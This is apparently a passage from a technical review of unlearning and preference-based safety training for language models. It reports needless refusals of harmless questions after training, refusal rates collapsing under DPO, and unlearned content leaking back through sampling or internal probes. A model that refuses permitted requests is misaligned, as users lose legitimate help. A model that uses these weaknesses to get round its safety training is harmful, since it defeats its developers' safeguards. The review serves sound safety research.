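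Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread to what harmful answers have in common. In a plot of the model's internal representations, answers to different harmful requests formed one cluster, apart from harmless answers. Harmful answers also share steps and stock phrases. In one unseen answer, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. In another, the probability of the opening word "Here" fell from 0.23 to about two in a hundred billion, while the probability of a similar opening in an answer about business etiquette fell only from 0.934 to 0.928. The plot shows a correlation, but it fits these results. It also explains the failure of refusal training, because disguised requests lay far from plain ones while the answers to both looked alike.

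The effect also spread to harmless requests. On 250 harmless questions worded to resemble dangerous ones, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.0 to 29.6 percent, compared with 4.4 percent after refusal training alone. Mistral's rose from 2.8 to 7.2 percent. The models mostly kept the underlying knowledge, giving useful answers to 97 and 99 percent of 100 harmless questions on related subjects. Circuit Breaker, a method that alters internal representations instead of answer probabilities, gave Llama similar protection with a refusal rate of only 5.2 percent, so needless refusals on this scale are avoidable.

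Generalisation was weaker when the harm did not depend on particular facts or steps. There are many ways to write a misleading article about a genocide, and a hundred negative examples cover few of them. In a further test with 240 questions from 16 categories of risk, many failures involved bias or hate, where the harm is often implicit, or topics such as privacy, where it depends on context. Generalisation therefore depends more on whether new harmful answers reuse content from the training examples than on their distance from those examples. *SafeLLM* (2025), a later unlearning method, produced reductions of a similar size. On questions about counterfeiting, it reduced the probability of the harmful content from 0.35 to $6 \times 10^{-9}$.

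### Probability that moves to the opposite answer

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that preference training can have the reverse effect. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for when the preferred answer becomes less likely even as the loss falls. This is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good answer, but they call it catastrophic if it moves to a much worse one.

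The simplest experiment used DPO to train a model on one prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, with single-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely.

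The explanation lies in the last layer of the model. The logit of a token $z$ is the inner product of a vector for that token, $W_z$, with the model's representation of the text so far. Raising $y_w$ and lowering $y_l$ moves this representation in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. For every token outside the pair,

$$\text{change in } \log \pi(z \mid x) \;\propto\; W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}) + \text{a constant shared by all such tokens}$$

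Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for disagreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (3, 1) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). The update direction is the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", or (−1, −1), which changes the logit of "No" by −2, that of "Never" by −4 and that of "Yes" by +2. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. Training also adjusts the vectors of "No" and "Never" themselves, which offsets some of this effect. Subtracting the vectors of two similar answers cancels the meaning they share, and the resulting direction can point away from that meaning.

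This matters for safety training because a model with some safety training often gives two refusals to the same dangerous prompt. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a benchmark, and labelled a refusal as better than a harmful answer. For over 70 percent of prompts both answers were refusals, so they used a reward model to pick the preferred one. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but after DPO Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The drop on test prompts was similar.

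To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal representations over all positions of the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Among sets of 512 pairs chosen by score, those with higher scores always had larger falls in the preferred answers' probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall. Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding ordinary supervised training did. Keeping more than 15 percent caused the loss of refusals to return.

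If their labels are correct, D2O and Safe Unlearning avoid one cause of this failure, because neither would use a refusal as a negative. The theory still gives a reason to choose anchors that differ clearly from the negatives, which fits the finding that D2O's anchors did little good without safety instructions. Deng and colleagues found a related fault in GRPO, which they call "lazy likelihood displacement", where penalties on wrong solutions held back the likelihood of correct ones. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds that this fault is worse when wrong answers have a low probability under the model or closely resemble correct answers.

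### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) examines the effect of penalizing improbable answers. Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a one-layer classifier, a training step that penalizes one answer lowers its probability and always raises the probability of the most likely other answer. Less likely answers tend to lose probability too, especially if the distribution is already concentrated or the penalized answer is already rare. They call this the squeezing effect.

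In the four-answer example, the first NPO step against C leaves D at about 0.10 and gives most of the freed probability to A. If C has already fallen to 0.0001 and the others have been rescaled, a further gradient ascent step of size 1 frees almost no probability, yet it raises A from 0.57 to 0.65 and lowers B from 0.29 to 0.24 and D from 0.14 to 0.11. This squeezing effect makes D, the unseen harmful answer, less likely. But if A and D had started with their probabilities swapped, the first NPO step would have raised D from 0.40 to 0.54. So when each answer has its own logit, squeezing tends to help if the model's most likely answer is safe and to make things worse if it is harmful.

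Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on small Pythia and Qwen models trained with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of the two answers in a pair and of ChatGPT rephrasings that the models never saw in training. Rephrasings of the rejected answers became less likely, though more slowly than the rejected answers themselves. Rephrasings of the preferred answers also became less likely, but even more slowly. The training therefore generalised in the intended direction, on top of a general decline. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the sequence formed by the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63.

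One proposed remedy is to train the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's answers over the standard model's 69 percent of the time, and Claude chose them 60 percent of the time. This remedy is awkward for safety training because it first teaches the model the harmful answers.

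Squeezing can also preserve forbidden content in different words. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied NPO to a 1-billion-parameter Llama on the TOFU benchmark. One forbidden answer said that a fictional author writes in English. Its probability fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English." To see whether this was typical, they collected many answers from the original model and grouped them by likelihood. The most likely group was closest in meaning to the forbidden answers, and its probability rose as NPO lowered the probability of the exact wording. Under gradient ascent, the group's probability rose at first and then fell as the model broke down.

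A one-step account need not describe a whole training run, however. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, took the finished model's answers to held-out prompts and checked, at earlier points in training, whether an update made those answers more or less likely. The gradient of a loss is a sum, so they could measure the contribution of the negatives separately:

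- Under NPO, the negatives moved the model towards its final answers throughout.
- Under DPO, on prompts like those in the training data, the preferred answers did most of the steering.
- On prompts from a different dataset, DPO's negatives at first worked against the final answers, and later moved the model towards them.
- Under PPO and GRPO, the negatives consistently opposed the movement towards the final answers.

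Removing DPO's negatives early in training lowered its win rate, so they were useful even while they opposed the final answers. This suggests negatives shape answers to unfamiliar prompts, but only late in a DPO run. The unfamiliar prompts tested helpfulness, so the result may not hold for harmful ones.

### Adding the answers that remain

If pushing down one answer makes its neighbours likelier, an obvious response is to add those neighbours to the negatives. Li and colleagues do this by sampling answers that the model finds likely and applying the unlearning loss to them as well:

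$$L_{\mathrm{BS\text{-}S}} = (1-\lambda)\,L(\text{original negatives}) + \lambda\,L(\text{sampled answers})$$

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with a retain loss, this method, BS-S, had a higher combined score for forgetting and utility than NPO at every share of authors, though by only 0.01 at 10 percent:

| Share of authors to forget | NPO | BS-S | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
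| 5 percent | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10 percent | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

BS-S assumes that the model's most likely answers contain the forbidden content. This assumption is reasonable for facts the model has memorised, but in the four-answer example BS-S would most often select A, the useful answer.

Robust Unlearning under Leak@k (RULE), from Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, avoids this by scoring the samples. In each epoch the model answers every question in the forget set several times, and the method adds the answers that reveal the most to the negatives. The reason for sampling is that most tests of unlearning look only at the single answer formed by taking the likeliest token each time. After NPO, one model gave irrelevant text when asked for a new bus route number it was supposed to have forgotten, but at least one of 64 sampled answers contained the number. The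 measure they propose is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

Here $S_j$ runs from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1. If each answer either leaks or does not, and $c$ of $n$ samples leak, the estimate is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Two leaks in 200 samples give a leak@64 of 0.54. Leakage rose steeply with $k$ for almost every existing method on three benchmarks. RULE kept leakage close to zero on TOFU, even with 128 answers per question, and on news articles it did better than the other methods at most values of $k$.

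Of these methods, RULE comes closest to sampling from the undesired distribution as training changes it. But it needs a reliable score for each answer, and it cannot add a harmful answer that is too rare to appear in its samples.

A model can still contain content that it is very unlikely to output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained small decoders on the internal representations of unlearned models and recovered much of the sensitive content on held-out examples. Current unlearning methods had mostly suppressed this content only at the output.

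### What distributional unlearning guarantees

A separate line of work provides proofs about whole distributions. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, ask which training examples to delete so that the remaining data no longer reflect an unwanted population. Let $p_1$ be the unwanted population, $p_2$ the one to keep and $p$ the distribution of the edited data. Then $p$ satisfies $(\alpha, \varepsilon)$-distributional unlearning if

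$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1, p) \ge \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2, p) \le \varepsilon$$

The threshold $\alpha$ sets a minimum distance from the unwanted population $p_1$, and $\varepsilon$ sets a maximum distance from the population to keep, $p_2$. If both populations are bell curves of equal width, the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is zero for $\alpha$ up to $\mathrm{KL}(p_1, p_2)$, because matching $p_2$ exactly already puts the model far enough from $p_1$. For larger $\alpha$, it is $\big(\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_1, p_2)}\big)^2$. For example, if the KL divergence between the two populations is 2, an $\alpha$ of 4.5 requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.5.

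The main guarantee applies to a predictor trained to the exact optimum on the edited data. Its average loss exceeds that of the best predictor for each population by at least $\alpha - \delta_1$ on the unwanted population and by at most $\varepsilon - \delta_2$ on the other. Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the KL divergences between each population's input distribution and that of the edited data. If the unwanted population differs from the edited data only in its inputs, $\delta_1$ equals the whole divergence and the first bound guarantees nothing.

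Allouah and colleagues also show that the choice of deletions matters. Their selective method, in its simplest form, computes the average of the examples to keep and deletes the unwanted examples furthest from it. The table gives the share of unwanted examples that each method had to delete to reach a halfway target for forgetting:

| Data | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves close together | 65% | 18% |
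| Bell curves far apart | 65% | 50% |
| Toxic comments | 100% | 85% |
| Spam messages | 90% | 75% |
| Cat photographs | 80% | 50% |

The real-data experiments retrained small classifiers, not language models. "Forgetting" toxic comments meant that the classifier recognised fewer of them, the opposite of what a moderator would want.

The KL definition also has a weakness, as the four-answer example shows. Let $p_1$ give C a probability of 0.75 and D 0.25, and let $p$ be the distribution with C removed and the rest rescaled. Removing C alone makes $\mathrm{KL}(p_1, p)$ infinite, so $p$ meets any removal threshold even though the probability of D has risen to 0.14.

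Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the divergences with a hypothesis test. Suppose someone sees a sample and must decide which of two distributions it came from. A trade-off function, $T(P, Q)$, gives the lowest achievable rate of mistaking $Q$ for $P$ at each permitted rate of mistaking $P$ for $Q$. The edited data must satisfy

$$T(p, p_1) \le f_d \qquad \text{and} \qquad T(p, p_2) \ge f_c$$

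The functions $f_d$ and $f_c$ are benchmarks, such as the trade-off for two bell curves a set distance apart. The edited data must be at least as easy to tell from the unwanted population as the pair that defines $f_d$, and at least as hard to tell from the other population as the pair that defines $f_c$.

This condition implies the KL version. It also bounds the total variation distance, which is one minus the overlap between two distributions. In the example with C removed, the total variation distance from $p_1$ is 0.86. It is below the maximum of 1 because D still overlaps, so this measure does reflect the remaining harmful answer. Pandey and Kulkarni work out which combinations of removal and preservation are possible for several families of distributions, including bell curves in any number of dimensions and Poisson counts. They also prove that both random and selective deletion fall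 short of what is possible.

None of these guarantees applies to NPO, D2O or the other losses. The guarantees about predictors assume retraining on the edited data, whereas training with these losses adjusts a model that has already learned from the original data, and it usually stops well before any optimum. The theorems about finite samples also rely on simple families of distributions. A bell curve of known width is determined by its centre, so a sample from one part of the unwanted population carries information about all of it. A few thousand harmful answers do not determine the distribution of all harmful answers.

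PMPO's reject-only objective has the closest form, since up to a constant it maximises $\mathrm{KL}(\mu, \pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, \pi)$. But $\mu$ covers only the negatives that developers have, and the objective preserves the whole reference model, including D.
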